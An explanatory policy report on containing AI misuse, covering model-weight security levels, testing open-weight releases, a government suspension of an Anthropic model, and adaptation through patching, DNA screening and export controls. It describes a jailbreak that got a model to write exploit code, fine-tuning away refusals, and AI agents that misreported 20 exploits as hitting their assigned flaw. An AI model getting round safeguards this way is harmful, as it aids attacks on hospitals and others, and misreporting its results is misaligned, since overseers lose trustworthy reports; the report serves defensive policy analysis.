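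Stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation also make stealing the weights more tempting, because they make it harder to use a model without safeguards in other ways. Anthropic made this point in its August risk report, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Five levels of security

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed security experts and AI company staff about how someone might steal weights. It lists 38 methods, from bribery to armed break-ins. Many are mundane. The breach at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although the software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

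RAND then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Several people to approve sensitive access, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
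| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent guards and encryption can still have its model stolen if a researcher leaves a spare copy on a less secure server.

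The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are far larger than the text the model sends to customers. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, the same theft would take 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The model could still send customers 500 answers a second, each 2,000 characters long, or about 43 million a day.

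RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them very useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first view for a service that sends only text, but images and video need much more capacity, and researchers often have to move large files.

The experts disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, whereas SL1 and SL2 are close to settled practice.

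### What the higher levels cost

The first two security levels mostly require a company to apply ordinary good practice everywhere. RAND expects security to reduce productivity and convenience much more from SL4 upwards. Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, which would leave many researchers waiting for someone else to run their experiments.

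SL5 would also change how companies build data centres. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a draft standard, written with advice from security staff at AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design puts development on a network with no outside connection and keeps the weights in even more isolated "enclaves" inside it. Each enclave must fit in one building, and staff would carry transfers above the data limit on encrypted physical media.

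That rule could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. The standard also calls for shielded buildings, vetted staff and chips with security features that current products lack. Companies have to plan these measures years ahead. The group behind the standard wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

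In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and was running ordinary work in them to measure how much research productivity it would lose, but its public update doesn't include a figure.

If security slowed a company's research by even 10%, the company would lose about five weeks a year to an unrestricted rival, and a two-month lead would be gone in less than two years. Theft of the weights could erase that lead in a day, so the slowdown may be worth accepting if theft is likely enough.

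The most valuable weights may exist before the security that RAND would recommend for them is in place. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to finish a broad programme of security improvements by July 2027, and the SL5 target is at least a year later.

### How secure developers are in 2026

AI developers now commonly promise to secure their models' weights. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found this promise in those of twelve developers. Google DeepMind's policy recommends security levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

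These are targets, and it is harder to find out what companies have achieved. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers don't state their level publicly. Anthropic comes closest to doing so. In February 2026 it said it aimed to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". According to the August commentary, Anthropic's standard covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies but excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic said no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop those attackers.

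Anthropic's claim excludes sophisticated insiders. In its February risk report, Anthropic defined them broadly as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This would include an angry engineer who runs those systems. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so Anthropic's claim falls somewhat short of that level.

A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates frontier companies at roughly SL3 and describes them as insecure against states. This fits Anthropic's account, except for the point about insiders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But the index grades safety as a whole, so a good grade doesn't establish that a company's weights are secure.

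Outsiders would struggle to check how well a company guards its weights. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including approval by a second employee and hourly logins for privileged accounts, but according to the August commentary, it redacted caveats on six of them. The redaction is reasonable, because publishing a list of weaknesses would help thieves. An independent inspector who could read the full version would be more useful to the public than a longer public report.

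Suppliers may be a weak point, and they are one of the routes on RAND's list. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection system and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. This got them past the access tiers, and for about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, which was then available only to selected partners. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never reached the weights.

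The levels may also offer less protection as attackers get better tools. RAND matched its measures to what criminals could do in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a working exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Stopping a gang that has a good open-weight hacking model may now require the defences that RAND designed against intelligence agencies.

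Guarding the weights also doesn't protect the methods used to produce them. In a later report, RAND explains that this know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes it much harder to contain than the weights. A spy who steals the methods still needs chips and time to train a model, so the developer keeps some of its lead.

### Testing a model before publishing it

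Publishing a model makes all this security pointless for that model, so a developer has to be confident beforehand that it can live with the result. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, recommend a risk assessment that considers how people might alter the model as well as how it behaves on release day. A developer could proceed like this:

1. **Train a copy to be dangerous.** Remove its refusals, then fine-tune it on biology or hacking with the best tools available. This estimates what a capable criminal could make of it.
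2. **Compare it with models people can already download.** Closed models are the wrong comparison, because their providers can still monitor and suspend users.
3. **Release it in stages.** Start with hosted access, then let selected researchers study the weights, and look for problems at each stage.
4. **Publish only if the added danger is acceptable.** If it isn't, keep the model hosted and test again when defences have improved.

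OpenAI took the first two steps before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. To make gpt-oss as capable as possible in each field, it trained the model on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing, and separately on hacking puzzles. The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High threshold in both fields. OpenAI thought gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than existing open-weight models did, but would not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to its decision to publish.

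This was a demanding test, since few criminals could fine-tune a model as well as OpenAI can. But it measured only what was possible with 2025 methods. The tools and training methods that people combine with published weights keep improving, so a developer should leave a margin for this, particularly if the altered model comes close to a threshold.

The moving baseline is a problem here too. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger can roughly double over 15 releases. A fixed ceiling, such as OpenAI's High threshold, would prevent this. GPT-6 Astra would already exceed that ceiling, because OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity even before fine-tuning.

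Staged release is also risky, because any researcher with a copy of the weights can leak it. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the weights were soon circulating online. RAND cites this as an irreversible leak of a leading model. It would be safer to have researchers use the model on the developer's computers until the last stage. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to security partners before releasing it to everyone, which at least gave some defenders a head start.

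### The case against publishing some models

Seger and colleagues accept that open software has done much good, but they argue that very capable models differ from ordinary software in ways that favour attackers.

A dangerous skill is harder to remove from a published model than a bug is to fix in an open-source program. A volunteer can often fix a bug in an afternoon, and users have good reason to install the fix. But researchers may not know which weights produce a dangerous skill, and removing it may damage useful skills. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, people who want the dangerous skill will keep the old one. Attackers can also study the published weights for weaknesses, switch off the safeguards and add new abilities.

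Seger and colleagues conclude that some future models should not be open, "at least not initially", until society is better prepared. In 2023, they thought that existing models arguably did not yet pose extreme risks. Since then, GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox and Kimi K3's success on a simulated network have supported their forecast for hacking. The evidence is weaker for biology, because the laboratory trial with novices had a null result.

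### The case for open models

Lawyers and economists who argue for openness usually start with competition. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that open models hold down prices and push companies to compete on efficiency and service. AISI's hacking tests did find that open models were cheaper, though they were also less capable.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, objects that free models discourage investment in better ones. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are worth the money, and points out that Linux copied many functions of Windows without ending investment in software. If Ball is right, open models would slow the arrival of new dangerous skills while spreading the existing ones. His objection therefore has less force for someone whose main concern is containment.

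Publishing the weights helps research. Anyone with suitable computers can repeat a test on Kimi K3 or try a new way of removing its dangerous skills, whereas only invited people can study GPT-6 Cyber. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers special access to closed models instead. This can work for a safety test, but the provider chooses who gets access and may refuse its critics. Researchers can also do much useful work on models well behind the frontier, so the benefit to research is a good argument for publishing many models but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous.

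The privacy argument for publishing weights has become stronger in 2026. The August commentary reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had wanted none kept. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send anyone its patients' records or a list of its unrepaired flaws. It may reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that it controls, if it can afford the hardware.

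Countries have a similar reason to want their own copies. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak everywhere, and an American provider can withdraw a service for commercial or political reasons, but nobody can withdraw weights that a country has already downloaded. A country that relies on a foreign company's open models still depends on that company to release the next one. For example, governments that had planned around Alibaba's earlier Qwen models can't download the large Qwen 4.

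CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that open weights could benefit the American military. The Pentagon could hire a second company to maintain or retrain a system if the first charged too much. The US Army has paid heavily for this freedom before. It rejected an aircraft bid over incomplete plans for sharing technical data, even though the bid was $3.6 billion cheaper. The military could also run open models on its own secure computers, though CSIS calls its evidence preliminary.

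Closed models can now run on secure computers too. Anthropic's February report describes Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The best version at that time used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was older and less capable than Anthropic's leading public model. Only Anthropic could change the weights. CSIS's point about maintenance therefore still holds. But the Pentagon could solve that problem without anyone publishing the model, by buying a private copy of the weights and the right to let other contractors change them.

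Defenders of open models also warn that restrictions would mainly send users to foreign models. This is plausible for users who need the weights. In December 2026 the best open-weight model on Raschka's list was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had trailed closed models by much less than Amazon's Ergo had. If American companies stopped publishing weights, a hospital that wanted to run its own model would probably choose a Chinese one.

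How much withholding a model helps containment, though, depends on how it compares with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding a weaker model achieves almost nothing, because criminals can already download something better. If the model is far ahead, withholding it keeps its extra skills from them for perhaps several months. Good foreign models are therefore a reason to publish models that match them, but they don't justify publishing GPT-6 Astra.

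Stout's best point is that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, while small open models could cheaply check emails for fraud or look through security logs. These jobs don't require a model that can break into a hardened browser. A developer could publish models that do them well and keep its strongest exploit-writing model closed.

### After publication

A developer that regrets publishing a model can ask hosting sites to delete it. Deletion makes the model harder for casual users to find, and it may be worth doing in the first hours, before many people have downloaded the file. People who already have copies can still share them directly, as they did with LLaMA. Deletion also hinders honest researchers, who are more likely to depend on the official page.

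Licence terms can forbid harmful uses or require companies that host the model to check their customers. A large company will usually obey, since it has money and a reputation to lose. Someone planning extortion is already risking prison, so the threat of a copyright suit won't deter him. The developer would also have to identify him before it could sue.

Cloud companies are a better target because the largest models need expensive hardware. A government or developer could press them to stop offering a dangerous model or to watch for customers running it. Stout says American law makes it hard to ban the model file because export rules generally don't cover freely published software and the emergency powers law exempts informational materials. Measures aimed at services have a better chance in court.

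Such pressure would stop a customer who wants the cloud company to run the model for him. It works less well against one who rents bare machines and installs his own copy, since the company may not look at what runs on them, and its other customers have good reasons to object to it looking. It doesn't work for smaller models that people can run on their own computers. If Epoch's 2025 finding still holds, a model that runs on a home graphics card will match today's frontier within about a year.

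## Acting after a skill has spread

Suppose a provider learns that a new trick makes its hosted model write ransomware. Because the weights are on its own computers, the provider can respond the same day. It could block the trick with a classifier or limit the affected function to vetted customers. It could also return everyone to the previous version, but this helps only if that version lacked the skill and customers' software still works with it. Withdrawing the model is the surest measure, but it also ends every harmless use.

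None of these measures can take back what customers already have. A criminal keeps the ransomware, and a rival keeps any answers it has saved for training.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

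The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that required a licence for any foreign person to use the models. According to S&P Global (2026), other agencies did not review it first, and a Commerce Department official told Congress that they didn't have to. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control laws, because it took rules about transferring sensitive technology and applied them to people who merely use a model.

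Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

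Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it asked to write the exploit could do so, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers, who could have used one of the other models. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted, although Amazon and the government took part in the review. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't fully assess its reasons. The government may have reasoned that a safeguard with one weakness, found within days of launch, probably had others.

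Customers lost access to Fable for about 18 days. The suspension also hurt defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, 18 days is roughly a tenth of the head start defenders can expect.

On 26 June the government allowed over 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again, while foreign partners had to keep waiting. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this exemption did not cover Fable. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable, which makes sense if the government trusted the customers more than the safeguards.

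The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes each blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though the technique, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing new.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common way of scoring jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon technique would score high on ease of use, since it needed only a simple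 request, but very low on what it added. A shared scale could have helped the government choose a narrower response, though someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a transparent process set out in law. It objected that a standard this strict would stop nearly all new releases, because every known safeguard has some narrow weakness. This is a good objection to withdrawing a model over one weak jailbreak, but it would be much less convincing if the jailbreak gave a novice most of what Mythos can do.

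### Planning for the skill to get out

Withdrawal is useless once people have learned a skill or open-weight models have it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments should plan for such spread from the start. She agrees that AI could soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but she doesn't think anyone can keep the necessary skills from them indefinitely.

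Toner argues that building an AI system with a given skill costs less every year. A rule about a fixed skill, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, therefore has to cover more and more people, while a rule about the most advanced systems always applies to a few large developers. She compares this to a nuclear weapon that needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

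She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a skill becomes widely available, to prepare for it. Developers can make the buffer end later by keeping their newest models closed, and start sooner by warning people earlier. For example, a bank that started work on the day OpenAI first warned about GPT-6 Astra gained nearly a month, which is a lot when the whole lag may be only four months.

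*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for choosing how to reduce the harm from a skill that has already spread. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less worthwhile to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when an attempt succeeds. For a hospital facing an extortion gang, avoidance might mean police cooperation that makes arrests more likely. Defence includes fixing security flaws in the hospital's software, and remedy includes keeping backups that the gang can't reach.

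The three kinds of measure multiply together, because

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose gangs make 200 attempts a year to hack a country's hospitals, 10% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If a free hacking model doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the loss would rise to $400 million. Moderate improvements could offset this increase if they reduced all three factors. Cutting the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost per success by 40% each would bring the loss down to about $86 million, less than before the model came out.

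### Repairing software first

Software suits this approach well, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too. OpenAI's largest published attempt was on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the run, which used GPT-6 Cyber before its release:

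1. **Choose where to look.** AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user's programs can reach and that matter for security, about 7% of the code.
2. **Look for flaws.** A second group of agents reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. **Check them.** Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724.
4. **Attack.** Agents tried the most promising flaws against a standard desktop system. They found 948 that let someone with a limited account take full control of the computer.
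5. **Repair.** The system wrote a patch for each of these flaws, and human researchers reviewed the work before sending anything to the people who maintain Linux.

The human review was necessary. In an early run, agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped those attacks.

The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 per flaw. In July, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had found 166 such flaws for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, which is about $3,100 each. Linux still had many flaws left to find after July, since the new model found over five times as many even though developers had strengthened the code during the three months in between.

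Each of these attacks requires an account on the computer, so an outsider can't use them to break in from the internet. But a gang that has stolen a receptionist's password could use one of them to take over her computer.

### How many flaws were repaired

The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners patched all the flaws OpenAI announced. That can't have been true of Linux when OpenAI published its results:

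| Linux flaws after ten days | Number |
|---|---|
| Working attacks on distinct flaws | 948 |
| Fixed in the main version of Linux | 61 |
| Fix in preparation | 43 |
| Under public discussion | 299 |

Only about 6% of the flaws had a fix in the main version. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) adds that the maintainers made these fixes on their own while the analysis was running. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches by the time it released the model, and that 588 of the 948 flaws had been unknown before the run.

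Patching went better for Firefox. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity, and OpenAI said Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of them. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that Mozilla has patched all 81. Mozilla has paid engineers and was an early user of the model, while the Linux maintainers received hundreds of reports at once.

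Finding software flaws is now easier than fixing them. In the first week of Patch the Planet, a programme that helps open-source projects use OpenAI's models, engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that overstretched maintainers face a "firehose" of findings and have to sort real flaws from false alarms. OpenAI later counted 858 issues found in 41 projects, 263 patches written, and 143 accepted. At most one in six issues had therefore led to an accepted patch, though some of the others may have been false alarms or needed no patch.

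The $1.2 million also doesn't include the maintainers' time. If each of the 948 Linux patches took four hours to check, two people would need a year to check them all. OpenAI has committed $17 million in API credits and direct support to open-source security. The credits help maintainers find more flaws, but someone still has to read the patches.

There are signs that repairs can keep up with newly found flaws. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". In the spring, Mozilla repaired a flaw that GPT-5.5 had found two days before a hacking contest, and five of the six entrants who had planned to attack Firefox withdrew, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The repair may have ruined several teams' attacks. But according to Google, the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January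 2026 to 10,740 in August, and attackers' use of flaws grew similarly. If defenders were clearly winning, attackers' use of flaws should have grown more slowly than disclosures.

### Getting the repairs installed

A repair protects only the computers that install it. If half of the computers still at risk install it in each period of *h* days, the share still at risk after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The table compares different values of *h* with a lag of four to seven months, counted from the day the repair comes out.

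| Half of the remaining computers install it every | Still at risk after 4 months | Still at risk after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 1% |
| 90 days | 40% | 20% |
| 180 days | 63% | 45% |

These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on ordinary maintenance. If the maintainers need two months to check and release the repair, even the fastest group still has a quarter of its computers at risk when the four-month lag ends. A browser that updates itself can easily get the repair in time, but a hospital scanner that nobody may restart without the manufacturer's approval probably can't.

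The table is too optimistic in assuming that attackers must wait until a free model can find a flaw by itself, because a published repair shows them where to look. GLM-5.3 used Firefox's fixes in this way, so hospitals that are slow to update may be in more danger just after a repair comes out than before. The same applies to the 299 Linux flaws under public discussion. Leaving flaws alone would be worse, because attackers will find them once their models improve. The lag of four to seven months can be used to find and repair flaws quietly, but once a repair is public, people may have only days to install it.

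Some measures help before anyone installs a repair. OpenAI recommends running risky programs inside isolation tools, so that taking over one program doesn't give an attacker the whole machine. Removing features that few people use also helps. When OpenAI ran its system against a hardened Linux kernel with fewer exposed parts, it found only 21 ways to take full control, so hardening seems to have left far fewer flaws to find. Each cost about $1,570 to find, not much more than on the ordinary system.

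### Biology and the control of DNA

A buffer of a few months is much less useful in biology than in software, because software can be updated overnight, while vaccines and protective masks have to be made and delivered for each person. Toner suggests starting with measures that work against many diseases, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, better systems for detecting outbreaks, and stockpiles of protective equipment, which a government can buy before it knows which virus to expect.

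Defenders have one advantage in biology, because making a virus takes physical materials as well as instructions, and a model can supply only the instructions. Toner mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the Biden administration's executive order on AI included. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, since it limits access to a resource the attacker needs. Unlike a head start in repairing software, which runs out, screening can keep working after everyone has the skill.

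The value of DNA screening depends on how much of the supply it covers. If nine out of ten DNA companies screen and each catches 95% of dangerous orders, a buyer who picks a company at random has about a 15% chance of getting his order. But a buyer who knows which company doesn't screen will go there. A law requiring the last company to screen would therefore achieve more than better software at the other nine. Screening also has to cover buyers who split a sequence among several companies, so that no single order looks dangerous, or who make the DNA on their own machines.

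The cost need not be high, because software can clear most orders. If a company received 100,000 orders a year, flagged 1% of them, and paid a specialist $100 to review each flagged one, it would spend $100,000, or $1 per order. The burden would fall mainly on laboratories that study dangerous viruses, whose orders would be flagged regularly. Newly designed organisms could raise the cost. A genome written by an AI model may not resemble anything on the list, so reviewers would have to judge what it does, which takes much more expertise.

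### Computing power and AI research

In AI research, the closest equivalent to DNA is computing power. Two groups with the same model can get very different research results. If each copy needed one chip, a company with 100,000 chips could run 100,000 research assistants, while a gang with eight chips could run eight. The company could also test the assistants' ideas in large training runs, which the gang couldn't afford.

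How long computing power stays scarce depends on what someone wants to do with it. Restoring a skill that a developer filtered out of an open-weight model may cost less than $100, so computing power is hardly scarce now for that purpose. Toner says that export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight of them in a basement. The controls can more realistically limit how many groups can build the largest computing clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

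How soon a small group can do a job between these extremes depends on how fast costs fall. The group may have to wait years to afford a large training run, much longer than the few months most skills take to reach open-weight models. But the skill at issue here is making AI research more efficient, so using it could shorten the wait. If someone publishes the weights from an expensive run, others can also use the model without the chips needed to train it.

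The largest computing clusters should stay scarce for longer, because the leading companies keep building bigger ones. Governments can control these clusters through chip and cloud rules, which could slow fully autonomous self-improvement at all but a few companies. The rules would not slow those few, which already have the chips, the models and the strongest reasons to try.

### Objections to relying on adaptation

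Adaptation may be too slow. Toner is pessimistic about the world's chances of adapting if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to this when it built GLM-5.3, which is much better at writing exploits, on the same base model as GLM-5.2. A defender who had planned around the older model would have had much less time to prepare than expected.

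Some people reply that defenders will always have better models than the ones criminals can download. A hospital could use next year's best model to defend itself against attacks that use this year's. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. It works best when the model can do the whole job, such as writing a patch. It does little for a water company that has to replace old control equipment, because a model can't send engineers to do the work.

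Adaptation can also be unfair. An AI company earns money from selling a skill, while hospitals, volunteers and taxpayers fund or provide much of the protection against it. OpenAI's subsidies cover part of the cost, but OpenAI decides how much to give and to whom. A developer could use the promise of adaptation to justify a release it would otherwise have delayed. It should at least be able to show which defences are in place by the release date and who paid for them.

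Some harms may have no adequate defence or remedy. A hospital can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic for their deaths. Suppose 1,000 groups could try to start a pandemic, and good defences left each with a 0.1% chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one would succeed that year is still about 63%. If restrictions on access kept the number of capable groups to ten, it would be about 1%. This is the best argument for holding some biological skills back as long as possible, even if the restrictions eventually fail. Toner accepts limited delays of this kind but objects to a permanent system of control that would have to watch more and more people.

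Researchers agree less about whether society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. Bernardi and colleagues include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among the risks society could adapt to. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She writes that societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but no experience with machines that are smarter and more capable than the people trying to adapt to them.

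## Making the limits hold across developers and countries

If OpenAI refuses to write an exploit for a criminal who wants to attack a hospital, he can ask another provider or download an open-weight model, so the refusal doesn't make the hospital any safer.

### Why one careful provider isn't enough

Suppose 1,000 criminals want a model that writes exploits, and three companies sell equally good ones. One company vets its customers so well that none of the 1,000 gets through. Perhaps 50 give up, and the other 950 go to its competitors. That company has paid for all the vetting but prevented only 5% of the misuse. If a second company starts vetting, most of the criminals move to the third. Most of the benefit comes only when the last company starts vetting too, and by then it is earning money from customers the others turned away.

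Honest customers also give companies a reason to set looser limits than their competitors. A freelance penetration tester who keeps getting refusals may pay a competitor that refuses less. That competitor gets her money, while hospitals bear the harm done by its less honest customers.

CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) expects governments and businesses to be more cautious customers than consumers. But a bank that buys an AI agent mainly wants one that won't leak its data or delete its records. It has much less reason to care whether the seller's AI also helps a stranger attack a hospital. This is a good argument for CNAS's recommendation to settle in advance who is legally liable for misuse, so that AI companies pay for more of the harm.

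A careful company can still achieve something while it is ahead, because nobody else can sell what it withholds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that who has to wait depends on who has a substitute. An intelligence agency with its own hacking tools loses little when OpenAI withholds a model, whereas a small clinic and a small gang both go without. Releasing the model would narrow their disadvantage, but total harm could still rise, depending on how well each can use it. Using it well also takes computers, data and staff, so a clinic with no security team might get much less from the model than the gang would.

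Restrictions can also push people towards suppliers that nobody monitors. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between governed and ungoverned sources of AI when a policy changes their relative cost. The policy may steer users as intended, accomplish little, or make uncontrolled spread worse. For example, if every hosted provider demanded weeks of paperwork, many honest testers would switch to open-weight models. Their money would fund better tools for running those models, which criminals could also use. Making the monitored service cheaper avoids this problem, so OpenAI's subsidies for defenders may also help containment.

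### How controls wear out

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) explains why a control can weaken even if the policy stays the same. In his framework, each actor compares the value of a skill with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the skill worth having. A government may tolerate some of them having it, but has to keep the skill from the rest, whose number grows. The controls fail if enforcement eventually costs more than the government can sustain. Sytsma doesn't treat this as inevitable, because several conditions have to hold at once and policy can influence most of them.

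Export controls and rules for cloud companies raise the cost of acquiring a skill, which deters only actors for whom the decision was already close. Suppose a skill costs $10 million and a control doubles the price. A gang that expected to make $12 million from it gives up. A state that values the skill at $1 billion pays the higher price, and a teenager with $500 couldn't afford it even without the control. If the price then falls by two-thirds each year, it is back to $10 million in under eight months, and the gang can expect a profit again.

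The next example is purely illustrative and isn't RAND's. Suppose the number of actors who want a forbidden skill grows fivefold a year. Enforcement costs $10 million a year at first and rises in proportion to that number, so after *t* years it costs

$10 million × 5ᵗ.

If the government can spend at most $1 billion a year, the controls last until the cost has risen a hundredfold:

*t* = ln(100) / ln(5) ≈ 2.9 years.

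The government could try to extend this in several ways.

| What the government does | How long the controls last |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2.9 years |
| Doubles the budget | 3.3 years |
| Cuts the number of would-be acquirers tenfold, once | 4.3 years |
| Finds enforcement whose cost grows with the square root of the number | 5.7 years |
| Both of the last two | 7.2 years |

Doubling the budget adds only about five months, and doubling it again would add only five more. The tenfold cut, which a very successful export control might achieve, adds 1.4 years. Enforcement whose cost rises only tenfold when the number of actors rises a hundredfold adds 2.9 years.

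The thousandth police visit to a suspect costs about as much as the first. The cost of checks at a few large suppliers grows more slowly, since one system can screen many customers. Sytsma recommends investing in methods like these checks and using the extra time to build defences. He also suggests concentrating on the inputs that turn a skill into harm, such as DNA for making a virus. These may stay scarce after the models become common.

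The example is optimistic because it assumes that the controls work perfectly until the money runs out, whereas real controls let some misuse through from the first day. If a single malicious user with the skill could cause a disaster, the controls may fail long before the money runs out.

### Making cheating unprofitable

A law that applies to every supplier would stop companies from undercutting each other, but only if breaking it didn't pay. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out how large the penalty should be. A company gains *V* from taking part in the regulated market and pays *C* to comply. Cheating saves the cost of complying and brings an extra gain *G*, less any other costs *H*. The regulator imposes a penalty *F* on a cheat with probability *p*꜀ and on an honest company, by mistake, with probability *p*ₕ. Complying is better than cheating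 if

*F* > (*G* + *C* − *H*) / (*p*꜀ − *p*ₕ),

and better than staying out of the market if

*F* < (*V* − *C*) / *p*ₕ.

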